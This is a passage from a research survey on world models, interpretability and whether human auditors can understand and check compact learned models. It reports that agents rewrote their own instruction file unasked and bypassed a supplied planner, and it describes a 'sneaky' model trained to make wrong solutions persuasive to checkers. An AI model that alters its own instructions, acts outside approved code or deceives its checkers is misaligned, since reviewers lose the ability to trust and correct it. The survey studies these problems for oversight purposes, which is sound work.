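If these results carry over to other environments, developers of the most capable agents will have less reason to maintain an explicit world model for performance and would have to want one for oversight. In Rodionov's follow-up at maximum effort, the verified variant scored 2.8 points higher than the text variant but used 3.4 times as many tokens. A developer who competes on cost would be tempted to drop the explicit model unless customers or regulators asked for it.

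The performance reason still has some support. The verified variant came first in every matched comparison, and ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. Rodionov leaves open whether explicit models would help more in longer, messier tasks or be too hard to maintain there.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores show the conflict with oversight more directly. With the Standard harness, people can read everything the model carries forward. The Provider Adapter adds internal reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, and with it the model scores far higher for less money. Even the visible notes are hard for outsiders to read, because Astra invented a shorthand in which `extend8 to3` means a planned change to a mechanism of colour 8. ARC Prize admired the shorthand's precision and density, but a reviewer would have to learn it first.

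Agents under pressure to save space can also shorten text in ways that don't help the reader. In one of Wu's experiments with a GPT model, the agents in all 26 workspaces rewrote their own instruction file without being asked, making it about 5% shorter, mostly by deleting articles and other small words. A developer who wants simplification to make oversight easier should therefore ask for readable code and test it on readers, rather than just ask the agent to be brief. Under Kepler's instructions, the agent should mark each claim in its notebook as checked or assumed, which helps a reviewer see where the evidence is weak.

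A model kept for reviewers is useful only if the agent acts on it. Rodionov's ablation told the agents to plan with their programs, but nothing forced them to. Kepler checks more, comparing the program's prediction with the result of each move and abandoning the plan if they differ, but it still allows a move when the program makes no prediction. The planner supplied with Kepler crashed every time an agent ran it, through five rounds of experiments. Wu didn't notice at first, because the agents wrote their own planners and kept winning. A reviewer who had approved the supplied planner would have approved code that played no part in the agents' decisions.

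An engineer overseeing the agent could close the first gap by blocking any move the program does not predict. *Memento 3* (2026) addresses a related gap. Its agent keeps a rulebook in words alongside the program. A language model judges whether the two agree, and a replay of the recorded moves tests the program. People could then read the rulebook first, but they would rely on the language model's judgement that the code does the same thing.

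Wu published the final programs and notebooks from 50 of Kepler's runs and calls the models auditable, meaning that others can recheck the recorded predictions, actions and scores. He does not report asking anyone to read the programs and find their mistakes.

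## Where do neural networks predict better, and can readable models be extracted from them?

Neural networks usually predict better than formulas or programs when the data are raw measurements such as camera images, and often also when a system has a very large number of interacting variables. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image from a camera above the warehouse consists of 921,600 numbers, none of which is the robot's position or battery charge. An agent in the ARC-AGI-3 games receives simpler data, in the form of grids of coloured cells.

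### Predicting video

In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the network sees each video with parts hidden and predicts a summary of those parts (a long list of numbers) rather than their pixels. The summary can therefore leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. Meta then trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the summary changes when the arm makes a given movement.

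The system needs a picture of the goal to move a cup. It then uses model predictive control, always choosing the sequence of movements that should end closest to the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in labs absent from the training data. WorldCoder and PoE-World could not have attempted this because both start from a list of objects.

An auditor could do little with V-JEPA 2's summaries. The network also has to infer from the image alone which direction counts as forward, so the researchers manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. A program would probably represent the camera's position as a named variable, but in V-JEPA 2 it is an unstated assumption, so accidentally moving the camera could spoil the predictions without anyone knowing why.

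### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people have spent decades writing physics code for it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System, which solves equations of atmospheric motion. Its ensemble runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

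*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared this ensemble with two neural ones on 2022 land temperatures. It also tested the physics forecasts with a common statistical correction, which turns the ensemble into a bell curve and adjusts its centre and width. The table shows the better of the two neural models, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. The overall error measures how far the forecast's probabilities were from the temperature that occurred. A record is a temperature higher than any in 1979–2017 for that place, month and time of day.

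| Measure | Physics code | Physics code, corrected | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in overall error, three days ahead | – | 14% | 25% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

WeatherNext 2 had the smallest error and forecast records about as often as they happened. The corrected physics code, which adds a simple correction to code that people wrote, is still a serious alternative for a reviewer. It got more than half of the improvement and missed no more records than WeatherNext 2. Its main fault was that it forecast records too often.

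Earlier studies had found neural models worse at extremes, but they mostly tested models that give a single number. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 30°C, it predicts 32°C, which is neither of the possible temperatures. An auditor who took 32°C for the most likely temperature would misread a model that was working as intended.

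The neural ensembles also coped with conditions beyond their training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on new records for 2022, again against the physics ensemble. The neural models did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew as the temperature went further past the old record. For wind, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer lead times. These results are compatible with Schwoebel and colleagues' finding that a small network failed completely on values ten times larger than those in training, because a heat record typically exceeds the previous one by a few degrees and so requires far less extrapolation.

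*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's neural ensemble with its physics ensemble and finds that the physics forecasts are substantially better at all the horizons it covers. Statistical correction removes much of the difference. But the neural system produces forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Neural forecasters also depend on the physics code. Most start from an estimate of the current weather that physics-based software assembles from observations. Their main training data, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, combines observations with a physical model. So the networks receive temperatures and winds on a regular grid, and people had already chosen those variables.

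### Somebody has to choose the variables

Even with good variables, searching for formulas becomes hard when there are many variables. The grid that Van Velthoven and colleagues used for their comparison has 29,040 points worldwide. If an engineer gave SINDy the temperature at every point and allowed products of up to two variables, its list would have about 422 million terms.

The engineer could avoid this by assuming that the same law holds everywhere and that only neighbouring points matter. With one point and its four neighbours, the list has just 21 terms. But a cloud smaller than a grid cell affects the temperature without having a variable of its own. People who write physics code add approximations for such effects and tune them, whereas a network can learn a correction that nobody has specified.

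Images don't directly provide variables such as the warehouse robot's position. When the robot moves by one cell, one number changes in the code, but thousands of pixel values change in the image. A formula over pixels would be enormous, and it would stop working if the lighting changed. Someone therefore has to supply an object detector, as for PoE-World. If the detector is a neural network, an auditor can read the rule that a loaded robot uses two units of charge, but not how the system decides that a robot is loaded.

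### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network might still learn the right variables and laws by itself, in a form people could extract. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planetary motion, where the law is known. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

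Next they tested whether the network could easily learn to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which anything that used Newton's mechanics would already have to compute. They trained it further on a small sample of correct forces from our solar system, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems. Finally, for each of five separate samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, they used PySR to find a formula that linked the network's predictions to the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.

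| Source of the forces | Formula recovered, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

When the researchers replaced the network with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR found Newton's law in every sample, so the nonsensical formulas were not due to a fault in PySR. But they don't describe what the network computes either. Three of them leave out distance, and cos(cos(…)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so it hardly varies. A search tends to return formulas like these when its target has no simple relationship to the variables. The formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions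 did not follow Newton's law, but we can learn little from them about how it predicted the orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances. Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the network better at recovering from its own errors in a rollout.

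What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it received. This was tested with linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces a chosen quantity. With only two past positions, a probe could recover the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, it could instead recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (R² of about 0.998). The first network therefore worked much like Newton's theory, and the second like Kepler's, which described orbits as ellipses without explaining them.

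The Kepler-like network predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is also a compact description that an astronomer could read easily. But it describes a planet that orbits a single star undisturbed, so it would be the wrong model for a spacecraft firing its engine. Tests on ordinary orbits would not reveal this limitation, and the Kepler-like network would score better on them.

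Probes can also mislead. A probe of the network with 100 past positions still gave an R² of about 0.9 for the force, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the network uses Newton's law. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. An auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as the one between short and long histories. The auditor also has to think of the right quantity to look for, which is easy for planets but hard for an environment that nobody yet understands.

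### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to a network's final outputs. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues had developed a method that instead fits formulas to separate parts inside a network, which the researchers arrange in advance to suit the problem. For a set of bodies that attract each other, it works like this:

1. The researchers build the model from two small networks. One takes the properties of a pair of bodies and produces a "message", a list of numbers. The other takes the sum of all messages to a body and predicts its acceleration.
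2. They train both on recorded motion, with a penalty on large messages. The penalty pushes most of the numbers in each message to zero. In two dimensions, about two useful numbers remain, which correspond to the two components of a force.
3. They run the trained model and record what goes into and comes out of each small network.
4. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each set of records.
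5. They put the formulas in place of the small networks.

The method makes the search much easier because the researchers need to find only the rule for one pair of bodies. Suppose four bodies pull on a fifth. The horizontal pull of one body is proportional to m × Δx / r³, where Δx is the horizontal distance, and this formula has seven nodes. The sum of four such pulls has 31 nodes and many more variables, while an exhaustive search can handle only about ten nodes.

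Cranmer and colleagues recovered several known force laws this way. They also extracted a new formula for how dark matter is concentrated, and it predicted better than the original network on data unlike the training data. An extracted formula can therefore be an improvement if engineers use it in place of the network.

However, the network's structure has to fit the environment. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. The experiment's designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. According to Liu and colleagues, extracting clean laws from general-purpose networks without such help remains unsolved.

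In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks trained on discrete tasks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps an internal state. For instance, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit has to store whether to carry a 1. If its internal states form two clusters, MIPS can label them 0 and 1, write a table with one row for each of the eight combinations of carry and input digits, and search for a short rule that reproduces the table. MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not program. These networks were tiny, and the internal states of a large network rarely fall into so few clusters.

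### Short explanations of large networks

Large networks need another approach, which is to break the network into parts and look for the shortest accurate description of them. A popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list, which people then try to name. The rewriting loses much of what makes the model good. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting the best autoencoders of the time at just one layer typically made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

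Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It tries to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible for any one input. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights contains a million numbers, while the simplest kind of component of that size takes only 2,000. One can then describe what the network does with a particular input by listing the components it uses. Because the components have to add up to the original weights, less of the network can be left unexplained than with an autoencoder. The first tests used toy networks with known mechanisms.

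Gauderis and colleagues express the goal of such methods as minimising the sum of two description lengths. The first covers the components and how they connect, which a computer can count. The second covers relating the components to concepts that people have. Rewriting a network improves the explanation only if it saves more bits in the first than it adds to the second. Suppose a rewrite shortens the structure by 500 bits but mixes the components for load and speed, which then take 800 more bits to explain. The whole explanation is then 300 bits longer. Nobody has a good way to count the second length, so in practice researchers mostly minimise the first.

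These methods have not yet fully explained any leading AI model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by dividing them into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), team researcher Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. He explained that the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

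Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them did. If this holds widely, auditors could study networks directly instead of relying on translations that lose information. But they would still have to work out how millions of understandable neurons combine, which is the same difficulty as reading a very long program.

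### Training networks to be short

Engineers can also apply MDL during training, so that the network is small enough to read from the start. In 2022 Nur Lan and colleagues did this with recurrent networks, minimising a description length that included the bits needed to state a network's units, connections and weights. They used an evolutionary search because standard training adjusts weights by tiny amounts and can't minimise a count of bits, which changes in jumps.

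One task was to recognise strings in which a number of a's is followed by the same number of b's, so the network has to count up and then down. Several of the networks were so small that the researchers could prove them correct for strings of any length. In 2025 some of the same researchers found that when training started from a perfect network, standard penalties on large weights pushed it towards an approximate one, while MDL kept the perfect solution.

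These results are the strongest evidence that compression can produce networks people can check. But they come from formal languages with exact rules, and evolutionary search is far too slow for networks with millions of weights. They also depend on including every weight in the description length, since Blier and Ollivier's prequential code shows that a short description doesn't, in general, require a small network.

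### Programs made of learned parts

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines programs with neural networks and starts from raw observations. Its system, NEO, receives observations from before and after a change. A network picks an operation from a numbered list, and a shared network applies it. NEO repeats this until the result matches the later observation, and the sequence of operations is its program for the change. Nobody specifies what the operations should be.

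In one test, an object moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The training data contain only changes of one to three moves, and some of the basic moves never occur alone. NEO still learned all four directions. It then had to infer a program from one example and apply it to a different starting position. When the training data included a third of the possible combinations, NEO was right 93% of the time on new combinations and 85% on longer sequences of up to eight moves. Networks that stored each change as a single code scored zero on both. NEO did worse on a test that involved multiplying numbers by sequences of 2, 3, 5 and 7. It scored 35% on new combinations and 4% on longer sequences, or 76% and 52% when it could try many candidate programs.

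NEO uses a simple form of MDL to set the length of each program. It multiplies the error after k steps by λ^k and picks the k with the lowest score. For example, if the error is 0.10 after one step and 0.08 after three, the scores with λ = 1.2 are 0.12 and 0.138, so NEO picks one step. With λ = 1.05, the scores are 0.105 and 0.093, so it picks three.

Too much of this pressure was harmful. In a version with a longer list of operations, setting λ to 1.2 reduced accuracy on new combinations from 98% to 16%, because the system learned compound moves such as "left and down" as single operations. The programs had about the right length with λ at 1.0, which puts no penalty on length, and at 0.8, which favours longer programs, so the success in this test is hard to credit to a preference for short programs. The score also counts only the number of steps, not the size of the networks that carry them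 out.

A NEO program might be "operation 7, operation 7, operation 3". An auditor could try each operation on a few grids and label them "down" and "left", which is much easier than interpreting a whole network. However, the shared network's weights determine what operation 7 does, and it could do something else near a wall. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the operations need not match human concepts or real causes. NEO also needs the outcome as input before it can explain it, so a planner would need another way to determine which operation an action causes.

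### Reading one model and running another

If an AI system plans with Python code, an auditor can read the code that makes the predictions. Extracting a formula or program from a neural network produces a second model alongside the network. Engineers can discard the network and run the extracted model, which the auditor can read, but its predictions may be less accurate than the network's. Or they can keep the network for its accuracy and use the extracted model to explain it, though that explanation may be wrong.

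Suppose an extracted warehouse program agrees with the network on 99.5% of the 80,800 combinations of state and action. The two then disagree on about 400. A planner that uses the network tends to choose actions that the network wrongly predicts will turn out well. These errors include ones that the auditor couldn't see in the program.

Gauderis and colleagues distinguish explanations that reproduce a network's outputs from those whose intermediate steps match the network's. The difference matters because an ellipse and Newton's law can give the same positions for an undisturbed planet. If an auditor extracted Newton's law from the outputs of the Kepler-like network, the law would be correct about planets but would mislead the auditor about what the network predicts for a spacecraft.

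Compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, test whether an explanation applies to a network. The researchers used small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, the obvious proof requires running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A proof can be much shorter if it uses an explanation, such as that the network gives most weight to the largest number, because much of the checking then involves the 4,096 pairs of numbers. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the proof gives only a weak guarantee.

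Proof length thus measures understanding without relying on anyone's impression of clarity. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But small deviations with no pattern added up and weakened the guarantees, even in these tiny networks. Such a proof also needs a precise definition of a right answer. This is easy to give for picking the largest number, but for a warehouse it would require a correct model of the warehouse.

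Engineers who keep the network could run the extracted program alongside it and stop the robot whenever their predictions differ by more than a set amount. The comparison would catch many mismatches in the situations that actually occur, but it would also cause some unnecessary stops. It would not catch errors that the program copied from the network.

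## Do people understand compact models and find their errors?

An auditor who can read the code that a planner runs still has to understand it and notice its errors. Researchers have tested both abilities in people, mostly with models much simpler than a model of a warehouse. Doing well on one didn't guarantee doing well on the other.

### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a linear formula, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of an apartment. The researchers adjusted the two versions to predict the same prices in nearly every case, so differences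 in people's behaviour came from how the model looked.

The first of the four experiments had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Guessing the model's prediction is the audit task of predicting by hand. People who saw the two-feature formula did this best, and people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who had a model but couldn't see its formula.

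The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Every participant could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Yet those who saw the formula stayed closer to its prediction than those who used the model without seeing its formula, and people without any model gave lower estimates than both groups. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

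This is close to finding a missing rule, since the formula leaves out the relation between bedrooms and bathrooms. But participants only had to correct a price. The version published in 2021 points out that someone can do that without understanding why the model went wrong.

The team suspected two causes. People who could predict the model's output accurately had just written down a high price, and may have stuck to it. The visible formula may also have given people so much to look at that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula no longer did worse. The fourth experiment dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and the disadvantage came back, so sticking to that guess can't be the whole cause. The disadvantage disappeared again when a message pointed out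 that the apartment was unusual.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and nobody asked them to review the formula, so professional auditors might well do better. The remedies are still easy to copy. For example, before reading the warehouse code, a reviewer could write down what should happen to a loaded robot with one unit of charge. The experiments also give some support to Ammann's plan for tools that show reviewers edge cases, although the researchers already knew that the flagged apartments were odd.

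### Does reading a learned program help?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed calling a machine learning system "ultra-strong" if people who read what it has learned perform better than people who study only the data. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first system to meet this criterion. The system used inductive logic programming, a kind of program synthesis that learns logical rules from examples.

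The participants were 43 students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. The researchers took the family relation "grandparent" and disguised it as a fact about fictional chemicals. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the concept. After they read the four rules that the system had learned, they averaged 5.24. Practice doesn't explain most of this gain, because students who received the rules straight away averaged 4.33.

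The experiment tested reading and predicting by hand, and the learned program clearly helped with both. It didn't test whether people could find errors, because the rules were correct.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 78 students, is more directly relevant to compression. The students answered seven questions about each of four family relations. Some programs had a helper rule for "parent". The helper cuts the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, the kind of change a search for short programs would make. The average scores below combine the versions with and without the helper.

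| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Students who named the relation correctly | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

The helper made no general difference. It may have improved scores for "great-grandparent" when the program used meaningless names such as `q1` and students had not yet tried to name the relation, but that effect could be due to chance (p = 0.09). "Ancestor" was the hardest relation despite its short definition, because the definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Every student also reached it last, so tiredness may have lowered their scores on it.

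Students who could name a relation answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Telling students to think of a name first did not raise their scores, so a correct name is probably more a sign of understanding than a cause of it. If a search returns a function called `f`, an auditor can therefore ask reviewers to name it and treat disagreement as a warning.

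### When an explanation makes people worse

The same line of research later found that correct rules can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands so that people would not recognise it. They analysed results from 58 online participants who had started with middling scores. All trained on example positions with the right answers, and half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned.

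The explanations had no clear effect on how well people played positions they could win in one move. They helped when a win took two moves and made people play worse when it took three. The rule for two moves is to choose a move that leaves you with two open pairs and your opponent with none. The rule for three moves contains that rule and adds several conditions, making seven clauses in all. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues estimate that online participants could handle about two clauses and students about four. They think people learned part of the longer rule and were misled by it.

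From this they propose a "cognitive window", in which a rule does harm if it is too complex for people to take in, and brings no benefit if following it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. They estimate mental work by counting the symbols in every expression a reader has to evaluate, so a short rule that takes many steps to follow counts as a lot of work. They set the window's limits using results from the same players whose results it is meant to explain, so the theory needs testing on other rules.

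Description length does not measure this kind of work. An older program for the same game uses only two basic concepts, making a move and having won. Its rule for winning in two moves is, roughly, to find a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning, so a reader has to imagine every reply. The newer program adds a third concept, "pair", which readers can check by looking at the board instead. Ai and colleagues calculate that the newer program takes less mental work for wins in two or three moves. An engineer who limits the number of concepts to save bits could therefore give readers more work.

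Teaching can somewhat widen the range of models that people understand. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning: LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice* (2025), some participants studied only examples of electrical circuits, while others also received explanations written by language models or experts. As the title indicates, the language models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy.

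### What makes a formula easy to follow?

If length is a poor guide to mental work, a search could instead use a measure based on data from people. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, built one from an online survey. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. The questions tested whether people could predict by hand what a formula does. Half asked for the formula's output or graph, and the other half asked how it behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is ever negative.

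For formulas with similar features, the researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by respondents' average confidence. They then fitted this estimate, as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the formula's size in nodes, n₁ is the number of operations, and n₂ is the number of operations, such as sines and roots, that are not basic arithmetic. The count n₃ is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations appears directly inside another.

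The formula for the robot's power draw, 40 + 0.6 × mass × speed, has seven nodes and three operations, so it scores about 76. The structures sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), which have the same length in exhaustive symbolic regression, score 69.8 and 65.3. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping a sine in a second sine lowers it by 8.6, so by this measure one nested sine makes a formula as hard to follow as nine or ten extra additions would.

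When Virgolin and colleagues searched using the estimate in place of size, they found formulas that were at least as accurate at the same level of trade-off. However, the estimate explains only about half of the variation in the survey scores. The survey's variables also had no meaning, so respondents could not have judged whether a formula was true.

A single measure may not suit every reader either. For *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) repeatedly showed 61 people two formulas and asked which was easier to interpret. A small neural network learned each person's preferences while the search for formulas was running. The learned preferences could differ greatly between people, and participants tended to prefer the formulas found using their own preferences. Auditors with different backgrounds might therefore disagree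 about which version of a model is readable.

### Do people believe shorter rules?

Readers also have to decide whether a rule is credible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports experiments in which 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgements about the plausibility of rules. To test whether length mattered, the researchers showed participants pairs of learned rules that differed in length but covered similar numbers of cases. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, film ratings and the quality of life in cities. Participants showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and in two of the four domains they tended to prefer the longer one.

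This measures acceptance, which isn't one of the audit tasks but can affect all of them. The researchers chose subjects on which participants couldn't reliably tell whether a rule was valid, and told them they didn't need to check. In that setting, extra detail may make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate. For example, a warehouse rule that a loaded robot uses two units "on dry floors, during a normal shift" might seem better researched than the plain version, even if every logged move was made under those conditions.

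The result is compatible with the evidence that larger models are harder to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Johan Huysmans and others in which people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. A model's structure can also matter. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people wrote descriptions from two kinds of rule collection. They were three times as accurate with independent rules as with a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. A long chain of `elif` statements in Python has the same structure as that list.

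### Conclusions that the model doesn't support

A clear model can also lead readers to conclude more than it supports. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 200 people in the UK. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts the risk of a disease. These were the model itself (a decision tree or a logistic regression equation), a bar chart of each factor's importance, a map of how the prediction varies with two factors, and a sentence on the smallest change that would alter the result.

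For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could check using it and one that they couldn't. The correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, the bar chart might show that body mass index and insulin affect the prediction, but not whether raising them raises or lowers the risk.

People understood the bar chart and the map best, but these also misled them most. Those who drew unsupported conclusions tended to be overconfident, while those who recognised the limits were less confident. The full model was harder to understand but less misleading. Each explanation needed its own test statements, which may account for some of these differences. Still, the pattern is a problem for hierarchical reading, which relies on short summaries. A reviewer who reads "charge use depends mainly on load" could easily assume that the robot's speed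 has been tested and found unimportant.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people notice an omission. But it is easier than the real task, because the researchers showed participants each open question. A safety officer would have to ask, without being prompted, where the people in the warehouse are.

### Reviewers who simplify too

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found that when people infer a wrong rule, it tends to be simpler than the true one. A simplified model errs in a similar way, so compression might be less safe than if people made a different kind of mistake.

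The researchers used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the same series as the ARC-AGI-3 games. A person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The data included 6,261 different wrong answers from 1,387 people. For each answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the true rule, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the wrong attempts.

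The edits could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers for comparison. On the first set of puzzles, programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the true rule, compared with 5.2% for correct answers. On the second set, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%. The estimated reduction was larger for longer rules, at 5.8% for a 7-line rule and 15.7% for a 28-line one. The other half of the wrong attempts may have followed more complicated rules, or none.

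These people were inferring rules, not reviewing them, so applying the results to auditors is partly conjecture. A reviewer is most useful when their errors are independent of those made by the search that produced the model. If the search dropped the extra charge for carrying a load because it appeared only four times in the log, a reviewer who studies the same log may well miss it too, and then find that the model matches their own understanding. Suppose the search and the reviewer each miss a rule 20% of the time. Both will miss it in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they miss the same rules.

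LeGris and colleagues also ran the reconstructed programs on the examples that people had seen. In only 1.7% of the reconstructed attempts did the program fit every example, and in another 20.9% it fitted some. On the first set of puzzles, about two-fifths of these partial fits matched only the first example or examples on the screen. Replaying the examples on a computer would therefore have exposed nearly all of these wrong rules. Synthesised world models have usually been through that check already, so their remaining errors are more like the 1.7%, where a wrong rule fits all the recorded data.

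### Help from AI, and training for legibility

Language models can do some of the reviewing. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors created training examples by inserting bugs into the code and writing the comments a good reviewer would have made. The trained model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. AI models have improved a lot since then, but they too would need the robot's logs or manual to catch a wrong charge.

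Engineers can also train a model to make its output easier to check. That same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a language model only to get school mathematics problems right made its written solutions harder to follow. They then rewarded the model for correct solutions that a smaller model could recognise as correct. People with limited time became better at checking its solutions, though it solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

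The training also included a "sneaky" version of the model, which earned rewards for wrong solutions that the smaller model accepted. People became worse at spotting the errors in those solutions. Training a model to satisfy a checker can therefore make right answers clearer or wrong answers more persuasive, depending on what the model is rewarded for. An engineer who adds a legibility score to a search for world models should test that score on faulty models as well as correct ones.

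### Planting faults in the warehouse model

None of the experiments above tested whether people can find faults in a learned model of an environment. A direct test could plant bugs in a model of an environment like the warehouse. Reviewers would get the model, some logs and the robot's manual, and report anything they considered wrong or missing.

The researchers would plant different faults for different audit tasks. One model might give the wrong charge for carrying a load, another might leave out the people in the aisles, and a third might contain the battery error that appears only after several steps. Some models should have no planted fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would record which faults each reviewer found, how many false alarms they raised, how long they took and how confident they were.

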